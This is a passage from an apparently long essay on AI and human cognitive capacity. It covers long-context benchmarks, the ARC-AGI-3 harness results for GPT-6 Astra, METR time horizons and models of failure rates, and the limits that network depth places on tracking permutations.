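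Each comparison is between two tokens. To represent a relation among many tokens, the model has to combine the results of these comparisons over several layers or write out intermediate steps. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons per layer, and one of 2,000 tokens about 2 million. This is why doubling the context length in standard architectures roughly quadruples the resources a model needs, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes.

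Generating one more token takes less computation than processing the whole text, because the network only has to compare the newest token with the others. Belcak and colleagues measured this computation for three models whose parameters are public. Expanding the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the computation per generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. A model's working memory can therefore be expanded, but it takes much more computation every time someone uses the larger window.

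### Stated and usable context

A model can accept a long text and still use it badly. *LongBench Pro* (2026) gave MiniMax-Text-01, which has a stated context window of 4 million tokens, an overall score of 45, lower than most models with windows of 128,000 tokens. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6's accuracy fell from 70.9% at 128,000 tokens to 26.6% at 200,000, although its stated window covers both lengths.

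How much of the window is usable depends heavily on the task. Looking up a single fact is now fairly easy. Earlier experiments found that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long text, but *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such effect when Claude looked up clearly defined facts, even with 97.5% of its window full. Combining facts is harder. In *Oolong* (2025), models had to classify many short entries and then answer questions about the totals, which depended on nearly every line. GPT-5's score fell from about 86 with 8,000 tokens of input to 46 with 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91 to 62.

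*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduces a version of this test in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, so the work grows much faster than the text. GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 on the ordinary test with 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1 on the pairwise version with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. Having to write out long lists of pairs may explain part of this failure, but it does not obviously explain all of it, given how low the score is.

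They then moved the text from the model's context into a programming environment, where GPT-5 could write code to inspect parts of the text, loop over them and send pieces to a smaller model. Its score on the pairwise test rose to 58, and to 76 when the models it called could make further calls, up to three levels deep. With only the stored text and the ability to run code, without calling other models, it scored 43.9.

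This is close to a direct test of Towell's claim about notebooks, and the result counts against it. External storage and a systematic procedure took a model from almost complete failure to moderate success on a purely relational task. But the questions specified which relation to look for, so the task resembles computing parity more than discovering it. The experiment can't show whether a model would notice an unexpected relation in text it sees only in pieces.

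Such procedures can also hurt performance. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction of this work, DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42.1% on the ordinary Oolong test when it could call itself through code. The same method lowered Kimi K2's score to 60%, from 86.6% when it read the text directly. If a mind can relate the material at once, breaking the work into pieces introduces mistakes it would not otherwise make.

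Belcak and colleagues doubt that models need long contexts. They put long documents in files and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read only the parts they needed, summarising their progress whenever the context grew too long. On seven sets of tests, Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it received the full text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher. Some documents were too long for the models' context windows, which probably explains part of the larger gains.

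None of these tests required a model to compare nearly every pair of items. Summaries should do worst on that kind of task, since any detail might matter to some pair. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a task, a system that relied on summaries scored 0.1, the same as GPT-5 alone. Belcak and colleagues accept that long contexts may help with some tasks, but their results show that most long documents contain only a small amount of information relevant to a given question. A larger working memory helps little with such questions, however well the model uses it.

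### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of memory management on a test score comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%.

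ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories, a process called compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

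| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Press coverage often compared the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. For comparisons between models, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recommends comparing the 62.7% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness.

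The model's parameters were the same in both columns, so the gap shows how much performance depends on what the model keeps between moves. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later measurements with Astra show a similar effect.

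Retained reasoning and compaction helped the model keep its conclusions over many moves, which is a different capacity from relating many things at once. The result isn't evidence for a larger working memory, because neither change enlarged the context window, and compaction reduces the amount of text in it. Both comparisons also made the two changes together, so they can't show how much of the gain came from each.

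The results show that notes can be a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them. Astra's notes were unusually precise and used a compact notation for rules, positions and plans, yet it did much worse with notes alone. Oddly, it scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

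A harness can also raise scores by supplying strategies for a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter is more general because it manages context the same way in every game. Astra's near-perfect score also came from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it learns these games efficiently. But people, whose working memory holds about four chunks, can solve every game, so even a perfect score can't show what a mind would gain from relating more things at once than people can.

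## Holding a task together over long periods

GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 much better when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Carrying reasoning forward depends on temporal integration, and longer tasks require more of it. A translator who spends a year on a long novel may mistake who is speaking in an early chapter and translate later scenes to fit the error. She may also drift from the formal style her publisher asked for, or forget how she translated a nickname 300 pages ago. Notes solve the nickname problem fairly well, but they help less with the mistaken speaker because the mistake will be in the notes too.

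### How errors add up

The simplest model of a long task covers only the accumulation of errors. Suppose a task has n steps and a worker gets each one right with probability p. Mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which success and failure are equally likely:

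n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a system with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. When accuracy is close to 100%, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

On a 500-step task, the first worker would succeed less than 1% of the time and the second about 61% of the time. Someone who saw only these results might think the second worker had a new ability, although each of her steps is only slightly more reliable. A test made of single steps could lead to the opposite mistake, because going from 99% to 99.9% looks like the last small gain before a ceiling.

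### Models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models follow this arithmetic. The task required no planning and no outside knowledge. Each model had a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

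All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, even without a chain of thought. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that failure rate, but Qwen3-32B scored well above 95% on the first turn, so the models were getting worse as they went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that a model reads before it answers. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers the record contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of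 mistakes will probably contain more.

Larger models handled long tasks better. Those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was correct, but errors in the record still made them perform worse. Such errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, so remembering less can help a mind avoid this kind of failure.

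Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up even four words when it answered directly, while R1, the version trained to reason at length, managed more than 100. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, the 18-fold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini would come from step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.81%, or about one error in 9,800 steps and one in 540.

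These were 2025 models on an artificial task, and a perfect score would not guarantee success at real work. Real tasks also let a worker go back and fix a mistake, which the scoring here did not allow.

### How METR measures long tasks

Most real work has no obvious steps to count, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

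METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model with tools and software that let it act, then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results and finds its time horizon, the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50% success. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

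GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Both estimates predate a March correction that lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

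The horizons are much less exact than they look. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the original suite had 170 tasks, of which 66 took people no more than 30 seconds. Only 14 took between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that one or two extra successes among these could raise a model's horizon considerably. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for recent models. It also found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind these figures.

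A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and finds almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 may have come from models passing through this 2-to-30-minute range.

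In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

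### Testing a constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the simple model to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This would explain how an agent could manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one that consists of two such tasks in a row. If it has a 50% chance of finishing the first 8 hours of work, it has a 25% chance of finishing all 16.

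The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough. The prediction fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

Noise could explain part of the shortfall. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the bottom of that range predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, longer than the reported 27 minutes, but the reported figure has a wide margin of error too. METR also calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. A few lucky successes on very long tasks would flatten that curve, which could raise the 50% horizon while barely changing the 80%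 horizon.

Another possibility is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has understood the problem seldom fails later. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for this reason. He was persuaded by a new analysis of METR's data that added a second number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

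Here t is the task's length in human time and s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. People's success rate on METR's tasks was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, whereas with a constant failure rate it would have dropped to 0.4%. For Opus 4.5, a k of 0.6 gives a predicted 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which removes most of the discrepancy.

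However, the same curves would appear if the failure rate were constant within each task but differed between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its combined 50% horizon is then about 194 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, although a single constant rate would predict 62. The hard tasks produce many early failures, and the longest successes come almost entirely from the easy ones. In this example, the failure rate appears to fall only because the two groups are averaged together, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote.

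METR's repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every such task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one in 64.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone cannot show that failure rates fall within tasks, and looks for other evidence in repeated attempts at the same tasks. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. For most of the leading models, both attempts succeeded more often than this predicts, which suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task or that difficulty is only loosely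 tied to human time. The result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance for every leading model in the newer suite when Zhao keeps only tasks with measured human times. But none of these tests supports a falling rate, and differences between tasks better explain Opus 4.5's shortfall.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of similar length also make the 80% horizon hard to estimate. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled these differences. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, he estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's own estimate on the newer suite was 42 minutes. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suggested that Moss's lower figure was too low because many human completion times in the data are guesses.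 He said people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

### Whether a longer horizon is a new regime

If long tasks were just chains of short ones, a longer horizon would not require a new kind of thinking. Ord notes that METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. That is what would happen if the failure rate halved every seven months and nothing else changed.

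A difference in degree can still amount to a difference in kind in practice. With a constant failure rate, an agent whose half-life is 10 minutes would complete an 8-hour task about once in 280 trillion attempts, while one with a half-life of 16 hours would succeed 71% of the time. But the gap is this large only if nobody checks the work along the way. If the task divides into 48 ten-minute pieces and someone can check each before the next begins, the weaker agent needs only about 96 attempts at single pieces to finish. Such an agent is therefore limited largely by whether it or anyone else can detect its errors.

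METR tries to exclude tasks that many people could easily divide among themselves, so it would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent doing this kind of task needs memory as well as accuracy, though it can sometimes shorten the work by finding a more abstract way to describe it.

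### Reliability and memory

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Much of this comes from refining models rather than enlarging them. R1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3, for example, came from training a model of the same size to reason at length.

Enlarging a model can also make it more reliable. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge and smaller models already did single turns almost perfectly. Taking a majority vote among a smaller model's attempts did not give the same benefit. We therefore can't tell from a longer horizon alone whether expansion or greater efficiency produced it.

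Taking away the written reasoning is one way to separate the two. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% horizon without a chain of thought is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks from METR's. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Models' ability to work without writing anything down has evidently grown fast. But even 40 minutes is far short of the many hours that leading models manage on METR's tasks when they can write and reread their reasoning.

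METR's time horizons reveal little about memory that lasts from one job to the next, because the tasks are self-contained. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in that time. Someone who has worked on the same software for three years would often be much faster. An agent's horizon could rise from 1 hour to 16 without the agent remembering any more of last week's work.

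An agent can keep files about earlier work and read them when it starts again. This external memory requires no change to the model's architecture. Files are good at preserving facts and decisions, such as which supplier delivered late, but they are worse at preserving skill, just as a pianist's notes on a difficult passage do not replace practising it. In most language models, the parameters stay fixed after release. Continual learning would update them as the model works, so that experience changed how it handled the next job. This would require redesigning the model, and it might allow the model to improve with practice as people usually do.

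Poor memory for context may be one reason agents do worse in ordinary jobs than on tests. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on real research work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam blames the messiness of real work, such as unclear goals and results that are hard to check, so his comparison can't show how much improving memory would help.

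Continual learning could also make self-conditioning worse. Sinha and colleagues could restore a model's accuracy by deleting its old answers from the record, but a mistake that has changed the model's parameters is harder to delete.

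## Depth of abstraction

A worker can also make a long task more reliable by describing it in a way that needs fewer steps. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, and someone who gets each addition right 99.9% of the time will reach the correct total only about 37% of the time. Someone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 needs just three operations and, with the same accuracy, will succeed 99.7% of the time. Here n stands for any positive whole number, so one short formula covers every such sum. Abstraction replaces many particular cases with one general concept, and people can build further concepts on it.

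The way abstractions build on one another is easiest to see in mathematics, where each level treats as one object what took many objects or steps on the level below. A child first notices that three figs and three coins share the number three. Multiplication then turns repeated addition into one operation, so 2 × 7 replaces a sum of seven twos. In algebra a letter stands for any number, so 2x + 1 describes doubling any number and adding one. Calculus treats whole rules of this kind, called functions, as objects in their own right. Differentiation, for instance, turns the function that gives a car's position at each moment into another that gives its speed. At higher levels, mathematicians study spaces in which every point is a function, and category theory describes patterns that many branches of mathematics share.

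### Whether each mind has a greatest height

Many people remember when they stopped being able to follow a subject. Some pupils get stuck at algebra. Some computer science students do well until they meet recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and some physics students can handle the quantum mechanics of single particles but not quantum field theory. One conjecture is that every mind has a maximum level of abstraction, which varies gradually from person to person. On this view, a student can learn each level below her limit from ordinary lessons, needs a lot of help at the limit, and makes no progress one level above it in any reasonable time.

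The same walls would appear if everyone could learn every level but each level took longer than the last. Suppose the time triples with each level. A student who masters the first level in a month would need three months for the second, nine for the third, and nearly seven years for the fifth. She would probably give up, even though she could in principle learn them all. Reaching higher levels would then be a difference in kind only in the practical sense.

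In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has spent four decades developing a programming language, describes how people learn its more abstract features. One of these takes any operation and applies it repeatedly. Users typically spend months or years getting used to particular cases and then grasp the general version quite quickly, but they can move up only one level of abstraction at a time. Several features that once seemed obscure are now familiar to many programmers, though their brains have not grown. But combinators, a very pure way of writing computations as bare symbols, remain almost impenetrable to most people after more than a century. Wolfram suspects that reaching higher levels depends partly on education and partly on the brain's capacity.

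A limited working memory does not by itself imply a maximum level of abstraction. Someone who has mastered a concept can hold it as a single chunk, so a student of calculus doesn't have to think about counting. But people sometimes have to unpack several levels at once, as when they read a sentence with three nested clauses. The stroke survivor who could no longer follow a second level of indirection seems to have lost this ability. A small working memory probably limits how many levels a mind can unpack at once much more than how many it can eventually learn.

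### Skipping steps

Wolfram explains abstraction as a way of skipping steps. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. He thinks the world is full of such processes, but that they always contain pockets of reducibility, which are regularities that allow a shortcut. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead without working through every day in between, because the motions of the moon and planets are regular enough. A useful abstraction captures one such regularity, and abstractions built on one another follow a network of them. Brains are bad at long computations and depend on shortcuts. Wolfram thinks no finite brain could explore the whole network, but a bigger one could probably reach further into it.

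He expects a bigger brain to change language too. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can contain millions of internal concepts, most of which have no name. A larger brain might use millions of words. Its sentences would be shorter and have fewer nested phrases, much as jargon lets specialists replace a phrase with a single word. Such a language would take longer to learn and make it harder to express anything slightly different from what its words already cover. More words would mean more concepts, though not necessarily more abstract ones. A larger working memory could allow more abstraction by letting speakers follow more deeply nested phrases.

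Wolfram comes closest to claiming a difference in kind when he discusses analogies between distant fields, such as applying an idea from relativity theory to biological evolution. Finding such an analogy requires knowledge of both fields, and no human brain can now hold the basics of every specialty. A bigger brain could, and he thinks this might let it do something fundamentally beyond people. A team of specialists could find some of the same analogies, but only if they happened to talk about the right things.

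Wolfram is more doubtful that a higher level of abstraction in itself requires a new kind of thinking. In his experience, most higher abstractions do not feel structurally different once he understands them, and the same patterns of reasoning apply to new objects. He allows a few exceptions, such as his own discovery that very simple rules can produce extremely complicated behaviour. His testimony is useful because he has long experience with high-level abstractions, but it is biased because he can report only on those he managed to understand. He might never have understood one that required a different kind of thinking.

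### Chains of permutations

Levels are easier to study in neural networks because researchers can count the layers. Most language models are transformers, which combine attention with a fixed stack of layers.

Five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out their final order after 1,024 successive rearrangements. Each rearrangement is called a permutation, and the 120 possible permutations of five cups form a set known as S₅. One method combines the first permutation with the second, the result with the third, and so on, which takes 1,023 steps in sequence. The other combines neighbouring pairs, reducing the 1,024 permutations to 512, then 256, and so on until only one is left after 10 levels. This grouping gives the right answer as long as the permutations stay in the same order.

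Both methods perform 1,023 combinations, but pairing does up to 512 of them at once, so a machine with enough parallel parts could finish in 10 rounds. Each doubling of the list adds another round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few layers for a long enough list, unless it can use a different method. For parity, a network can count all the ones in a string at the same time and check whether the total is odd. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for five cups.

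Complexity theorists have good reason to think that no fixed-depth transformer can combine permutations of five objects in lists of every length. Earlier proofs, which Merrill and Sabharwal summarise in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), show that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers. Combining these permutations is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If one fixed-depth transformer could handle lists of every length, the two classes would be identical. Hardly anyone expects that, but nobody has ruled it out, and *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) still makes the limit conditional on the classes being different.

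Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve the problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Their design uses 4 layers for each doubling of the length plus 5 more, so 1,024 instructions need 45 layers, or 89 if the model repeats the same block of layers. A fixed number of layers limits the length of the list, but that limit can be very high in practice. Without repeated blocks, 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 layers for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, apparently because they leave out a rounding step.

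They then trained transformers on an equally hard version of the task that uses half of the 120 permutations, and measured the longest list each network could process with at least 95% accuracy. Between 6 and 24 layers, this length doubled with roughly every 4.8 extra layers. On that trend, the deepest network they trained should manage about 310 instructions, and 1,024 would take about 32 layers. Widening the network, which increases how many numbers it uses to represent each token, helped far less. Making a 6-layer network eight times wider raised the length from about 9 to 30. If that trend continued, reaching 1,024 by width alone would require a width that is a 45-digit number.

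Deepening and widening a network both expand it, so the benefit of expansion depends heavily on which dimension grows. A critic who had seen only the wide networks might conclude that expansion had stopped helping. However, the comparison covers just one kind of task, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that width may matter more for problems that require a lot of knowledge or divide easily into parallel parts.

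With chain of thought, a shallow network can also solve the task by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction and reading it back before the next. Each pass then needs only one combination, which the network could learn as a table of 120 × 120, or 14,400, entries. This removes the limit on the list's length but takes about a thousand passes through the network. A much shorter chain of thought would not be enough in general. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, the model is still confined to TC⁰.

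Since a shallow network can solve the problem by writing out intermediate steps, extra layers don't create a difference in kind in the strict sense. They save time, in this case by replacing about a thousand sequential steps with ten levels. Even that saving may be impossible for some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, where many steps may have to wait for earlier ones. Under another standard conjecture, a network whose depth grows only logarithmically cannot solve such problems.

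A transformer can also have enough layers for a problem but too little working space. Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a network of links, as a chain of inferences connects a premise to a conclusion. Every 2 additional layers double the length of the paths it can detect, so 80 layers would in theory be enough for 2.1 billion points. But the design also needs blank tokens as working space, and their number is the cube of the number of points. A network of 128 points needs more than 2 million blank tokens, about twice the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol.

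The cups example shows how many levels of computation a network can complete in one pass. It does not show how abstract the network's concepts can be, since a permutation at the tenth level is no more abstract than one at the first. A network that has learned what a derivative is stores that concept in its parameters and does not rebuild it from counting each time. Its number of layers therefore limits how many new levels it can build in a single pass, much as working memory limits how many levels a person can unpack at once.

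### Networks that loop

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer learned to combine lists of only up to 6 permutations of five objects, and its accuracy fell to chance by 12, even with eight times the usual training. A network with the same number of layers that passed its internal state from one token to the next handled every length in its training range.

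How often feedback arrives matters. The model in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tracked 64 swaps of five objects perfectly when feedback arrived after every token. When it arrived only after every fourth token, accuracy dropped to 19.6%, but the model still got about 99% of 64-bit parity problems right. This fits the theory, since parity has a shortcut that does not require following every step in order.

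Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that running more loops after training let a looped network combine facts in longer chains than those in its training examples. Too many loops made its answers worse, an effect they call overthinking.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked inside two such networks as they followed chains of relations, like finding the city where a person's mother's employer is based. The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens. One network kept its current answer in a fixed place and moved to the next relation at each loop, using an internal signal to mark which relations it had already used. On inputs of 20 tokens, the researchers replaced the state of the fourteenth relation with its state from after the network had used it. The network's accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%.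 Adding back the signal for "not yet used" restored it to 93.8%, the normal level. This is good evidence that the network was reusing a general procedure on inputs longer than those it had trained on.

On much longer chains, the signals faded and the networks rarely corrected their mistakes, so errors built up. The networks could also reach correct answers by exploiting patterns in the task without representing every intermediate result, so a correct answer to a 20-step problem does not prove that a network took 20 steps.

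A network can loop enough times for a task and still be unreliable. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, a transformer that looped once per instruction got 68.2% of 40-permutation lists completely right and none of the lists of 1,000, because it had not learned to perform the same small step accurately every time. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates its internal state at every token, fell from 99.9% to 85.8% between the same two lengths. A simple table of which arrangement can follow which, compiled from the training examples, was exact even at 1,000.

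The related claim that networks benefit greatly from deciding how long to think also needs caution. Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, trained small recurrent networks on permutations of five objects. In one family of tasks, they moved a network's internal state from one problem to another partway through, and the answer followed the transplanted state in 83% to 92% of cases, a clear sign that the state carried the computation. But letting the network choose how much computation each problem received improved its score by only about 0.001, after correcting for a difference in how the researchers read out its answers. That difference accounted for almost all of an apparent gain from 0.698 to 0.921.

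### Whether a narrow mind abstracts better

Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that tight limits on capacity are an advantage because they push people to find better abstractions. This contrasts with the discussion so far, in which more capacity has looked helpful or at worst useless. Suppose a mind has to find one concept among 10,000 and can examine C of them at a time. It can put the concepts in groups of C, put those groups in larger groups of C, and so on. Searching from the top down then takes about log(10,000) ÷ log(C) levels, with up to C examinations at each. That makes 7 levels and up to 28 examinations if C is 4, or 2 levels and up to 200 examinations if C is 100. Without any grouping, the mind might have to examine all 10,000.

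By this count, the best group size is about three, close to the four or so chunks that humans can hold. But the count adds up every examination separately, even when a mind can make many at once. A mind that can examine 100 concepts at once needs 2 rounds, while the narrower mind needs 7. The wider mind could also use groups of four whenever that took less work. The calculation therefore shows that hierarchies are efficient, but not that a small working memory is better than a large one. Aenugu's remaining argument is that a mind with plenty of room may never feel the need to organise its concepts.

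The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1614 John Napier complained about the tedium of long multiplications and introduced logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Group theory grew partly out of mathematicians' repeated failure to find a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations, which led them to study permutations of the solutions instead. The property of five-object permutations that rules out such a formula also makes the cup problem hard for transformers with a fixed number of layers.

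Aenugu treats boredom and frustration as evidence that working with the current concepts now takes too much effort. Looking for a new concept is worthwhile if finding it and then solving the problem with it is expected to take less effort than carrying on. The rule is sensible, but she accepts that a bottleneck does not itself produce an abstraction and that nobody has shown that boredom causes one. The historical cases also involve only human mathematicians, so they can't show whether someone with ten times Napier's working memory would have ignored logarithms or discovered them sooner.

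In experiments discussed in the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), some non-human primates remembered where numbers had briefly appeared on a screen much better than people did. The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa has proposed that people's smaller short-term memory helped drive the emergence of language and other ways of combining concepts. Oudeyer finds the idea promising but admits that his own version is still imprecise. People differ from other primates in many ways, including overall brain size, so this comparison alone can't show that a smaller short-term memory had this effect.

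Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, locates the useful bottleneck in communication between minds. His "embodiment factor" is the ratio of how much a mind can compute to how much it can communicate. This ratio is enormous for people because speech is slow. Reading *War and Peace* aloud takes around 60 hours, while a computer can send the text in under a second. A person sharing a complicated thought therefore has to compress it and rely on the listener to fill in the rest.

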